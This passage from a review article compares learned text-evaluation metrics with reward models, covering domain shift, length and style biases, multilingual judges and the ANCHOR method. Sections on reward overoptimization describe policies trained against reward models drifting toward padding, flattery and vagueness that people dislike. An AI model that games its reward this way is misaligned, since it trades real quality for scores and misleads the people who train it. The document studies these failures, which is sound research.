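DAE is the most informative case because it learned from human labels. It was trained on XSum summaries from the two older groups of systems. On the newest XSum systems it scored 73.1%, 6 points ahead of the next best detector, so its training carried over to better systems on the same dataset. On the newest CNN/DailyMail systems it came last of the five specialized detectors. The change of dataset seems to have reduced its performance more than the change of system.

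A likely reason is that systems make different kinds of factual error on different datasets, as Goyal and Durrett (2021) found in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*. They also found that simple artificial errors, which are often used to train detectors, don't resemble the real errors on XSum, and that human labels marking exactly where errors occur were more useful for training. MetricX-25's trouble with half-trained translation systems may have a similar cause, if the artificial examples in its training data didn't resemble those systems' output.

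But the CNN/DailyMail figures are less precise than they look, because they depend on the threshold below which a summary counts as faulty. Tang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each source dataset and group of systems, sometimes from few examples. When they instead used one threshold for all the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries, QAFactEval rose from 61.6% to 67.8%, SummaC-Conv fell from 70.3% to 61.0%, and DAE moved from last place to third. DAE still led on XSum after this change.

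For every detector, the thresholds were higher on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum. Heavily reworded summaries tend to get lower scores even when they are accurate, so a threshold set on CNN/DailyMail would reject too many good summaries on XSum. A scorer can therefore still rank texts correctly on a new dataset even though the same score means something different there.

### Summaries by language models

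AggreFact contains no summaries by ChatGPT or similar large language models. Tang and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of fine-tuned systems, but existing detectors could not reliably find the errors in GPT-3's summaries.

Casola and colleagues collected newer ratings for 48 documents in 12 genres from the GUMSum dataset, which has five human-written summaries per document. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o also summarized each document, and three graduate students in computational linguistics rated all nine summaries without knowing which were human. They chose Claude's summary as the best 17% of the time and any given human-written summary 9% of the time. As in recent translation tests, a human-written reference was no longer a safe standard of quality.

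At the level of single summaries, the metrics correlated weakly or not at all with these ratings, and less than they did for the older systems in SummEval. This is consistent with metrics getting worse on stronger systems, but there are other explanations. GUMSum differs from SummEval in genre and raters as well as in systems. The four models' average relevance scores also all lay between 4.07 and 4.26 on a five-point scale, so range restriction may also have lowered the correlation.

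The researchers mainly studied how much a metric depends on who wrote the reference. They repeatedly picked one reference per document at random, ranked the systems, and calculated the average tau between the resulting rankings. A value of 1 means that the choice of reference never changes the ranking.

| Metric | Kind | SummEval (older systems and language models) | GUMSum (language models only) |
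|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | learned metric | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| BERTScore | embedding metric | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| METEOR | surface metric with synonyms | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-1 | surface metric | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| BLEU | surface metric | 0.38 | 0.28 |

BLEURT, the only learned metric here, gave the most stable rankings, but stable rankings can still be inaccurate. A metric that ignored the reference and preferred longer summaries would score a perfect 1 for stability. On SummEval, BLEURT agreed with people less than ROUGE did when it had a single reference, and it overtook the surface metrics only when it had more. The GUMSum column is also rough, since four models make only six pairs.

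ROUGE scores can depend more on the choice of reference than on the choice of system. When Casola and colleagues scored each human summary in SummEval against the others for the same article, the ROUGE-1 scores spanned about 35 points on average, while the scores for all the systems' outputs spanned less than 20. CNN/DailyMail's original highlights are especially poor references. When measured against ten newly written summaries, they scored lower than almost every system on metrics that count shared words.

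More recent work tries to build a metric for each new task instead of reusing an old one. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates criteria for a prompted judge, adds suitable existing metrics, and weights them all using fewer than 100 human ratings. In one test that resembles summarization, a language model wrote product descriptions from customer reviews. The new method's scores correlated with people's approval at a tau of 0.38, compared with 0.27 for a plain prompted judge and 0.19 for the best existing metric.

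A method that learned to combine only existing metrics scored −0.21 on the same task. Human ratings from the new task were not enough when none of the metrics measured what people cared about there. The test had only 100 examples in total, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### A reward model that scored summaries

One of the first large reward models for text scored summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI had people compare about 65,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and choose the better one in each pair. The researchers trained reward models on these choices with the Bradley–Terry loss, then used the rewards to train a model that writes summaries.

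"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" tested its reward models on CNN/DailyMail without further training. The larger one, with 6.7 billion parameters, matched a labeller's choice 66.5% of the time, while two labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

As with translation ratings, the agreement between two labellers is not an upper limit on how well a reward model can do. A perfect scorer would always pick the summary that most labellers prefer. If labellers are equally reliable on every pair, an agreement of 66.9% implies that each picks the majority's choice, and so agrees with the perfect scorer, 79% of the time, because 0.79² + 0.21² is about 0.669. At the other extreme, if labellers are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the perfect scorer would agree with a single labeller only 66.9% of the time. The true limit is somewhere between these two figures,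 so the reward model may have been nearly perfect or may have had clear room to improve.

Summary length is a simple alternative explanation. According to the paper's appendix, always choosing the longer summary agreed with labellers 62.4% of the time on the news articles, while ROUGE agreed 55.2% of the time. The larger reward model was only 4 points better than this length rule. For the smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the main text reports 62.4% agreement but the appendix reports 64.8%.

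Other tests on summaries show that the reward model learned more than length. When the researchers swapped people's roles in a summary, so that the wrong person did something, the larger model preferred the original 97% of the time. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the model preferred the edited version 83% of the time, nearly as often as other people did (84%). But when the edits also made the summary shorter, it preferred them only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. A bias towards length does more harm where people don't also prefer longer summaries.

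Stiennon and colleagues also compared metrics on summaries from stronger models. On pairs of summaries from models trained only to imitate human summaries, ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time. On pairs from the model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance. The learned reward models still agreed with labellers on 62% of those pairs, even though the model that wrote the summaries had been trained to raise its reward model score.

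That ability depended on how hard the researchers optimized. During training, the summary writer did not receive the plain reward r(x, y) for a summary y of a post x. It received

r(x, y) − β × ln( probability of y under the trained writer / probability of y under the original writer )

The second term penalizes the model for drifting from the original summarization model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The smaller β is, the further the model can move towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including summaries unlike any that people had compared.

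The researchers trained a series of summarization models with different values of β against an earlier version of the reward model, and labellers compared the models' summaries with the reference summaries. With light optimization, labellers liked the summaries more. With stronger optimization they began to like them less, although the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually the rewards were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

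When the researchers used a milder kind of optimization, generating many summaries and keeping the highest-scoring one, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. The negative correlation appeared on Reddit posts, the same kind of text that the reward model had learned from, so it arose without a change of subject or dataset.

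## What reward models share with learned metrics, and where they differ

Researchers have measured the failures of learned metrics for much longer than those of reward models, so it is tempting to carry the results over. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Reward models and learned metrics are both pre-trained language models that developers fine-tune on a limited stock of human judgments.
2. In learned metrics, the fine-tuning is where the loss of agreement on new domains arises.
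3. Both can learn cues that go with quality in the training data but not elsewhere.
4. Reward models should therefore fail in the same places as learned metrics.

### The same kind of model

Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models and learned metrics do nearly the same job, and that the two fields keep repeating each other's mistakes. In a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other.

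Gehrmann also compared the translation metric COMETKiwi with two prompted judges, GPT-4o and Aya Expanse, on a test for reward models. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) built the test from human-rated translations of WMT's 2020 and 2021 texts. A scorer has to pick the better of two translations, and in the hard part the two translations have similar human scores. The table adds Gureja and colleagues' results for two reward models trained on preferences. All figures are percentages of correct choices.

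| Scorer | German–English | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| Eurus-RM 7B | 59 | 61 | 74 | 82 |
| URM-Llama-3.1 8B | 67 | 60 | 72 | 74 |

COMETKiwi, with only 550 million parameters, matches or beats the much larger judges on translations out of English but does worse than both on translations into English. Each figure comes from 100 pairs, so the margin of error is 7 to 10 points and the lead on English–Chinese could be chance. Gureja and colleagues also report 85% on English–Chinese for two other prompted judges. COMETKiwi averages 68% over the four directions, about the same as the two trained reward models.

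The result is good evidence that metrics and reward models can do the same task. It is not evidence of how well they do it on unfamiliar text, because COMETKiwi was tested on the kind of text it was trained on. The same limitation applies to Gehrmann's other experiment, in which language models judged whether an article supports its summary. A metric fine-tuned on ratings from that dataset had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, while the best prompted model reached 0.50.

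Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, went further and trained a translation metric as a reward model. ReMedy learns from pairs of translations of the same source, with a variant of the Bradley–Terry loss:

−ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m )

Here x is the source and the reference, and the margin m is the difference between the two human scores. Training with this margin encourages a larger gap in reward when people saw a larger gap in quality.

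ReMedy, which is built on the same language model as COMET-22, ranked 85.8% of system pairs correctly on WMT's 2022 data, compared with 82.8% for COMET-22. At the segment level, ReMedy scored 55.4% and COMET-22 scored 54.5%. The training loss may not explain the whole gain, since ReMedy also computes its score from a single vector for the whole input, while COMET averages over words. When Tan and Monz used a larger ReMedy instead of xCOMET to choose training examples for a translation system, the system's BLEU score rose from 28.6 to 29.8 and its scores on four learned metrics rose slightly, but nobody rated the translations by hand.

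The preference data used to train reward models do not always come from direct human judgments. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three preference datasets, and only one contained choices that people had made for the purpose. Another inferred preferences from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. In the third, a language model wrote both answers, following instructions to make one better and the other worse, for example by being unhelpful. Such data are cheap enough to cover far more subjects than WMT's ratings, which should help on new domains. But the labels can also be wrong in consistent ways, and a reward model will learn those errors too.

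### Where the gap arises

The evidence for the second step comes mainly from Zouhar and colleagues' biomedical experiments, which cover only one metric and one new domain. A better language model helped BERTScore but not COMET, and extra medical ratings closed much of COMET's gap. Among detectors of factual errors, ChatGPT lost more accuracy on newer summaries than the specialized detectors did, although it was not fine-tuned on the labels.

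The best comparable evidence for reward models comes from a test that Gureja and colleagues translated from English into 23 languages. Prompted judges' scores fell by 3% on average, while those of reward models trained on preferences fell by more than 8%. Size can't fully explain the gap, although many of the prompted judges are very large. On ordinary chat questions, Gemma 2 9B lost 0.6 points as a prompted judge, while the trained URM-Llama-3.1 8B, which is about the same size, lost 20.8. These two have different base models, so a cleaner test would compare URM with a prompted version of the Llama model it was trained from.

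### Length

The third step has the most evidence. A metric that receives only the translation can do surprisingly well on WMT data, as the sentinel metrics showed. The corresponding cue for reward models is the length of the answer.

Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each of their three datasets. They generated eight answers to each prompt and calculated the correlation between the length of an answer and its reward.

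| Training data | How often the longer answer was the preferred one | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human choices) | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack Exchange (upvotes) | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD (generated) | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, people preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than not, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the longer answer wins 56% of the time and the model can find no other pattern in the choices. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model gives the longer answer a 56% chance, which takes a gap in reward of

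ln(0.56 / 0.44) = 0.24

The reward gap is small, which is appropriate when the data favors longer answers only 56% of the time. But the longer answer gets the higher reward in every pair, so the ranking always favors length. The less a model learns about quality, the more its ranking depends on weak cues like this one. The reward model was least accurate on WebGPT, where reward also correlated most strongly with length.

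The training records fit this account. Singhal and colleagues tracked the difference in reward between the two answers in each training pair and found that it stayed near zero for most pairs. Most of the pairs that the model ranked confidently and correctly were ones where the longer answer was preferred, while most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred.

Balancing the data so that long and short answers won equally often did not work reliably. On WebGPT it removed the correlation with length but cut accuracy to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD the correlation barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62. It worked better to add pairs in which the "worse" answer was a good answer to some other prompt, so that length alone could not identify the winner. This reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 with no loss of accuracy.

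### Style, jargon and vagueness

Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more information. To separate style from substance, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write a correct and an incorrect answer to each of about 1,300 prompts. Each answer came in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. The correct answer has the richer style in "easy" comparisons, the styles match in "normal" ones, and the incorrect answer has the richer style in "hard" ones.

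A scorer that responded only to substance would do equally well on all three, while one that responded only to style would get 100% on easy pairs and 0% on hard ones.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| OffsetBias-RM 8B | 84.6 | 72.2 | 50.2 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

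Skywork-Reward had the best overall average of nearly 40 models, but style alone moved its accuracy by 42 points, and it scored only 28.4% on hard mathematics pairs. SOLAR had the highest accuracy on hard pairs in the table but did worse on easy ones, so it seems to favour plain, short answers. A high score on hard pairs therefore does not by itself show that a scorer ignores style.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each cue, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to add more of it and change as little else as possible. Three people then compared each rewritten answer with the original. The cues' average correlation with people's choices was slightly negative (−0.12), but their average correlation with a reward model's choices was clearly positive (0.36).

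All four reward models in the study learned from the same preference data, so the researchers could look for the cues in that data. When only one of two answers used a list, the answer with the list won 65.5% of the time. An answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. As the third step describes, the reward models still favoured jargon in the new comparisons, although people liked it less than the training labels suggested.

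The other cues fit this pattern less well. People liked lists even more in the new comparisons than in the training labels, and lists were the cue on which the reward models disagreed with people least. Length, vagueness and flattery were related to the training labels in about the same way as to the new judgments. A change in what people like therefore can't explain the models' preference for vague answers. The models may have exaggerated a weak pattern in the labels, as with length, or acquired the preference in pre-training. Prompted judges also favoured vague answers, and they favoured flattery far more than people did (roughly 75–85% of the time, against 50%).

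When the reward models were trained on extra examples in which the answer with the cue loses, their disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon, while disagreement on lists and flattery rose slightly. Average scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that average would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

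Some tests also contain such cues. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches labelled data for shortcuts, and applies it to RewardBench 2, the successor to that test. In one part of the test, greater length and heavier formatting mark the rejected answers. The usual bias towards long, formatted text would therefore lower a reward model's score there, while a bias towards short, plain text would raise it. In the safety part, an apologetic refusal predicted the label correctly every time.

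*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce reward models' bias toward padding and flattery by tying the reward to the prompt. It trains a second network to recover the prompt's intent from the answer alone, and uses that network's errors to steer the reward model's training. Padding and flattery would suit almost any prompt, so they give the network little information about the intent. In the paper's tests, the network picked out the shorter and less flattering answer 87.7% of the time. *RM-Distiller* (2026) instead trains a reward model to draw on a generative language model's judgments. It did much better than a standard Bradley–Terry model on a test of known biases.

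### Wording and meaning

A reward model can also rely too much on particular words. The extent depends on how it computes the reward. Razin and colleagues showed this by comparing explicit reward models, which use a linear head, with implicit ones, which use the probability of the answer.

Take a single training step on a prompt x with a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. If only the linear head changes, an explicit model's reward for some other answer changes by

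step size × (1 − P) × ⟨h, h⁺ − h⁻⟩

P is the probability that the model already gave to the person's choice. The vectors h, h⁺ and h⁻ represent the other answer, the chosen one and the rejected one, each together with its prompt. The angle brackets denote the dot product. The other answer's reward rises if its vector is more like the chosen answer's than the rejected one's. Since language models tend to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, a paraphrase of the chosen answer gains too, even if the two share no words.

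An implicit model's reward for answer y to prompt x is β × ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), where π is the trained language model, π₀ the original one and β a constant. Raising the reward of "Yes" means making "Yes" more probable. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, so some others must fall, possibly including that of "Sure". Training can therefore lower the reward of an answer that means the same as the chosen one. For the simplified case of one-word answers and fixed vectors, Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit model is no more accurate than chance on words that were not in its training data.

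They then trained both kinds of model to favour four phrases of agreement over four phrases of disagreement. Both kinds ranked every pair correctly when tested on the original phrases. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had learned to rank the paraphrases backwards.

Experiments on real preference data gave a more mixed picture. These are average accuracies for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

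| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | General chat | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| General chat | Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another test | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

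After training on mathematics, the implicit models failed completely on differently worded solutions, as the theory predicts. After training on chat, they were less accurate than the explicit models on paraphrases, but they had also started lower, and their accuracy fell by 4 points, compared with 9 for the explicit models.

The order reverses on a new subject. The explicit models' scores fell by 13 points from chat to mathematics or code, while the implicit models' scores rose by 7. The rise suggests that the new tests were, if anything, easier, so harder tests probably don't explain the explicit models' fall. COMET, which is built much more like an explicit reward model than an implicit one, also did poorly on a new subject.

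Liu and colleagues also found that implicit models beat explicit ones, by 2 to 5 points on RM-Bench across four sets of training preferences. The two studies are compatible because RM-Bench consists mostly of mathematics, code and safety questions, which are a change of subject for a model trained on chat. The advantage depended on dividing by the original model's probability. Without that step, the implicit models scored 6 to 14 points lower and fell behind the explicit ones. A raw probability mostly measures how predictable a text is, as with the translation metric UvA-MT.

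### Differences that could change the outcome

Even if the first three steps hold, reward models could fail in different places than metrics do, or more or less severely, because the two differ in several ways.

A reward model may have to score a far wider range of text than a translation metric does, including poems, medical advice and refusals of dangerous requests. More of its inputs will be unlike its training data, which should make degradation worse. Shallow cues such as length can also affect scores more when there is no single correct answer. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training against a reward model left the length of answers to mathematics problems almost unchanged. On open-ended questions, average length ranged from 400 tokens (word fragments) after training on mathematics prompts to 729 after training on chat prompts, compared with 668 for the original model.

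Reward models usually have no reference answer. Gehrmann notes that metrics still do worse without references than with them, and that the same is true of prompted judges. The lack of a reference should also make degradation worse, though perhaps not by much. The largest ReMedy lost only about 1 to 2 points on WMT's 2022 data when it had no reference. A bad reference also can't make a reward model's scores worse if the model doesn't use one, as seems to have happened with chrF and BERTScore in 2025.

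People disagree more deeply about answers than about translations. Two translators may differ in strictness, but they usually agree that a wrong fact is an error. Suppose 70% of the people whose choices trained a reward model like detailed answers to some type of question, and 70% of a new group like brief ones. If the model has learned the first group's taste perfectly, it will match 70% of that group's choices and 30% of the new group's. Translation metrics offer little guidance on this failure, and collecting more ratings from the first group would not help. Gehrmann adds that reward models often encode one organization's rules, such as which requests to refuse, so they may not carry over to another organization at all.

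Training a reward model on pairs has the advantage that the model can't reduce its loss by scoring from the prompt alone, because the loss depends only on the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. A metric trained on absolute scores can reduce its loss this way, by learning which source texts tend to get bad translations.

A drawback of pairwise training is that it leaves the overall level of the scores arbitrary. When Tan and Monz trained a version of ReMedy with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, its rewards drifted up to an average of 17. Penalizing rewards outside −3 to 3 brought the average down to 1.3 and raised accuracy by 7 points. Pairwise training should therefore make degradation slightly milder when someone compares answers to one prompt, but worse when they apply a fixed threshold across many prompts.

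Larger base models should help, especially on unusual inputs. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) trained a translation metric in three sizes on the same roughly 60,000 pairs in *Remedy-R*. The metric writes a short analysis, then gives a score from 0 to 100. An untranslated copy of the source, or a translation into the wrong language, should score close to 0.

| Size | Copied source, with reference | Copied source, without reference | Wrong language, with reference | Average agreement with people, WMT 2022 |
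|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 77 | 90 | 44 | 71.9 |
| 14B | 11 | 28 | 15 | 72.4 |
| 32B | 3 | 1 | 8 | 73.4 |

Agreement on ordinary translations improved by only 1.5 points from the smallest model to the largest, while the worst failures nearly disappeared. Developers who checked only their usual test set would have missed most of the benefit. Standard reward models don't write an analysis before scoring, so they may gain less from size. On RM-Bench, the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron was no better overall than the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward (69.5% against 70.1%), although style affected its judgments less. The two models were trained on different data, which may matter as much as their size.

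Finally, developers train models against reward models, which should make degradation much worse. A metric usually grades output that nobody has optimized to score well on it. During training against a reward model, the outputs shift towards whatever it overrates, so its mistakes become more common in the text it judges. Developers sometimes train translation systems against metrics too, which carries the same risk.

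Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the rise in reward during training with a reward model came from length. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. The remaining share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. Replacing the reward model with a formula that rewarded only a target length produced almost the same improvement. On WebGPT, language models used as judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from training with the learned reward. These judges may themselves be biased toward long answers.

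The problem looks milder in newer work. In *Where and What to Reward?*, correcting for length and formatting lowered the win rates of models trained on open-ended prompts by only 2.4 to 2.9 points and did not change their ranking. But a weak cue can still matter a great deal under optimization. A reward gap of 0.24 barely affects accuracy on a fixed test set, yet it decides every choice between otherwise equal answers, and training repeats that choice thousands of times.

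## Reward models on new prompts, responses and preferences

A reward model can meet unfamiliar material in three different ways, and a test that mixes them won't show which one did the damage.

New prompts ask for something the training data did not cover, such as help with another subject or in another language. Medical abstracts were much the same kind of change for COMET. New responses answer familiar prompts but read differently from the training responses, for example because a different or stronger model wrote them. The closest translation results are those on half-trained systems and on language models that translate nearly as well as professionals. New preferences arise when different people judge which response is better, or when people judge by different criteria, even if the prompts and responses are familiar. Translation has no close equivalent, because its raters mostly agree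 on what counts as an error.

### Translating the prompt, the response or both

An early experiment tested new prompts and new responses separately. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project on the pairs of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, where the prompt is the post to summarize. LeVine's team then machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and kept the original human choices as the right answers.

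| Translated text | Accuracy | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – | 14.5 |
| Posts | 70.3% | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Summaries | 65.7% | 6.6 | 20.0 |
| Both | 64.4% | 7.9 | 19.8 |

The last column compares the model's confidence with its accuracy. The confidence in a choice is the Bradley–Terry probability of the higher-scoring response. LeVine and colleagues sorted the choices into ten bins by confidence and calculated

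calibration error = sum over bins of (share of choices in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error. That average would be about 87% on the original pairs and 86% on those with translated summaries, so confidence hardly changed while accuracy fell by almost 7 points.

The loss on translated posts may be small because the model depends little on the posts. Even when LeVine and colleagues replaced them with random words, accuracy fell less than they expected, so the model apparently scored the summaries largely on their own, as the candidate-only sentinel does with translations. A scorer that makes little use of the prompt will seem robust to new prompts, but it also can't detect whether a summary is faithful to the post.

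The researchers also inserted, deleted and replaced increasing numbers of words at random. Light damage to the summaries lowered accuracy faster than confidence, as translation had done. Under heavy damage, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. The model's confidence was therefore a useful warning sign only when the text was obviously broken. A detector that treats pairs with low rewards as unfamiliar did somewhat better than chance. Given one original pair and one translated pair, it would pick out the translated one 73% of the time when the summaries were translated and 63% of the time when the posts were.

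Poor translation could explain some of the loss, since a clumsy French version may obscure the difference between two summaries, but it probably doesn't explain most of it. Razin and colleagues used a much better translator, GPT-4.1, to paraphrase or translate chat responses, and their standard reward models still lost about 9 points. However, the two studies used different models and data.

The same models' performance fell more when the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code. But this changes both the prompts and the responses, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop.

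Other early results were more encouraging. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 distribution shifts and found that reward models based on LLaMA did remarkably well on the most extreme of them. This was partly because the models gave higher scores to text that a language model would predict, which was often the better response. The models often failed on shifts designed to expose such shortcuts, for example when a prompt offered "$100" for answering incorrectly. Methods that used the models' internal representations helped, but still scored close to chance or worse on 6 of 15 shifts. A small change of wording that breaks a shortcut can therefore do more harm than a large change of subject that doesn't.

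None of these experiments keeps the prompts fixed and changes only the model that wrote the responses. Stiennon and colleagues came closest when they tested reward models on summaries from a model trained with human feedback, but that model had been trained to score well, which is a separate problem. A cleaner test would collect human comparisons of pairs of responses from an older and a newer model to the same prompts, then select pairs on which the raters agreed equally often.

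### Other languages and cultures

When Gureja and colleagues translated a reward-model test into 23 languages, the scores of trained reward models fell more on average than those of prompted judges. The trained URM-Llama-3.1 8B scored 79.8% in Spanish but 64.0% in Hebrew, while GPT-4 Turbo stayed between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language. The ten highest-scoring models lost an average of 6.2 points on ordinary chat but only 2.3 on reasoning, where a correct response is usually correct in any language. Better translations raised the scores, so imperfect translation caused some of the loss.

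LLMs prompted to act as judges may treat the same answer differently in different languages. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) gave five models the same correct answers across 25 languages and asked whether each was correct. Agreement between languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither larger model size nor multilingual training directly improved agreement.

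That figure overstates how inconsistent the judges were. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), and chance agreement is very high when nearly every verdict is "correct". On one question-answering set, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of only 0.14, yet its verdicts in two languages would have matched about 96% of the time. On summaries, GPT-4o had a much higher kappa, 0.54, but its verdicts would have matched only 79% of the time.

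Translated tests also assume that the best response is the same everywhere. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a test in ten languages where the right response depends on the culture, described in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. Its questions cover local customs, values, safety and idioms. The value questions come from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions. A language model given the correct cultural information wrote the right response, and other responses came from models given mismatched information. The scorer picks the right response from four, so guessing scores 25%.

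The table shows two of the best prompted judges and two trained reward models. The last column is a simple average over the other nine languages.

| Scorer | Kind | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | prompted judge | 71.5 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | prompted judge | 71.5 | 76.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | trained reward model | 75.9 | 72.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | trained reward model | 77.5 | 70.3 |

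The trained models outperform the prompted judges in English but fall behind them in other languages. A harder test in those languages can't easily explain this, because the prompted judges do better there than in English. Similarly, on medical translations, surface and embedding metrics improved while COMET got worse. However, the English questions about idioms were unusually difficult for prompted judges, which exaggerates the contrast, and judges may recognize the style of responses written by models like themselves.

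Every kind of scorer did worst on values and best on safety. Zhang and colleagues also found that explicit cultural labels and linguistic patterns influenced most of the reward models' scores more than the cultural content did.

### Learning from one dataset and testing on another

The most systematic evidence on new preferences comes from Le, Cao and colleagues' *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026). They used three datasets of choices between more and less helpful responses, and three of choices between more and less harmful ones. They trained each reward model on one dataset and tested it on all three in its group.

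The study mainly examines weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the training data for a larger one. This setup stands in for a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The researchers also trained the larger models on each dataset's own labels, and those results show what happens to ordinary reward models. The table averages the accuracies of two 8-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen.

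| Test set | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another in the group | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.0 | 61.8 | −10 |
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 68.5 | −11 |
| UltraFeedback | 77.4 | 73.0 | −4 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.6 | 67.3 | −5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 88.7 | 94.4 | +6 |
| RAIL | 91.5 | 85.1 | −6 |

Each row keeps the test fixed and changes only the training data, so differences in difficulty between the tests don't affect the comparison. They would strongly affect a comparison of one model across tests. For example, a Llama model trained on Anthropic Harmless scores 72.5% on its own test and 92.6% on PKU-SafeRLHF, which would look like a large gain from moving out of domain. Even with the test fixed, PKU-SafeRLHF is an exception, because models trained on the other two datasets beat the ones trained on it.

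The average loss is 5.2 points, but it can't all be due to different preferences, because the datasets also differ in response length and in how they were labeled. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. For Anthropic Helpful, human raters chose between two responses. HelpSteer3 combines graded preferences from several annotators, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. Le and colleagues call this a compound shift and do not try to separate its parts.

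### Weak labels and ANCHOR

In the weak-to-strong experiments, the researchers trained a small model, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on half of a dataset. The small model then labelled the other half for an 8-billion-parameter student. The labels were probabilities, so if the small model gave response A a 70% chance of being better, the student learned to give it a 70% chance too.

A student model could do well on the dataset it was trained on and poorly on others. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 75.7% on HelpSteer3, better than its teacher, but 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, barely above chance. Le and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on weak labels moves the student's internal vectors away from the broadly useful features learned in pre-training and towards features specific to the source dataset.

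Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the original model during training and penalizes the student for moving away from it:

loss = preference loss + λ × average of (student's vector entry − original model's vector entry)²

The average is over the entries of the final-layer vectors for the words of each response. The student can hardly learn the task when λ is large and is unconstrained when λ is 0. Le and colleagues chose a λ of 0.0001 based on accuracy on HelpSteer3 and used it throughout.

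ANCHOR raised the Llama student's 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful to 61.2%, which is slightly better than training on HelpSteer3's own labels. In the same transfer with Qwen, it lowered accuracy from 59.4% to 56.8%. These are the averages over all the datasets and both model families:

| Training | Same dataset | Other datasets | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teachers, original labels | 78.04 | 71.43 | 6.61 |
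| Large models, original labels | 80.24 | 75.02 | 5.22 |
| Large models, weak labels | 79.23 | 73.87 | 5.36 |
| Large models, weak labels and ANCHOR | 80.35 | 74.79 | 5.56 |

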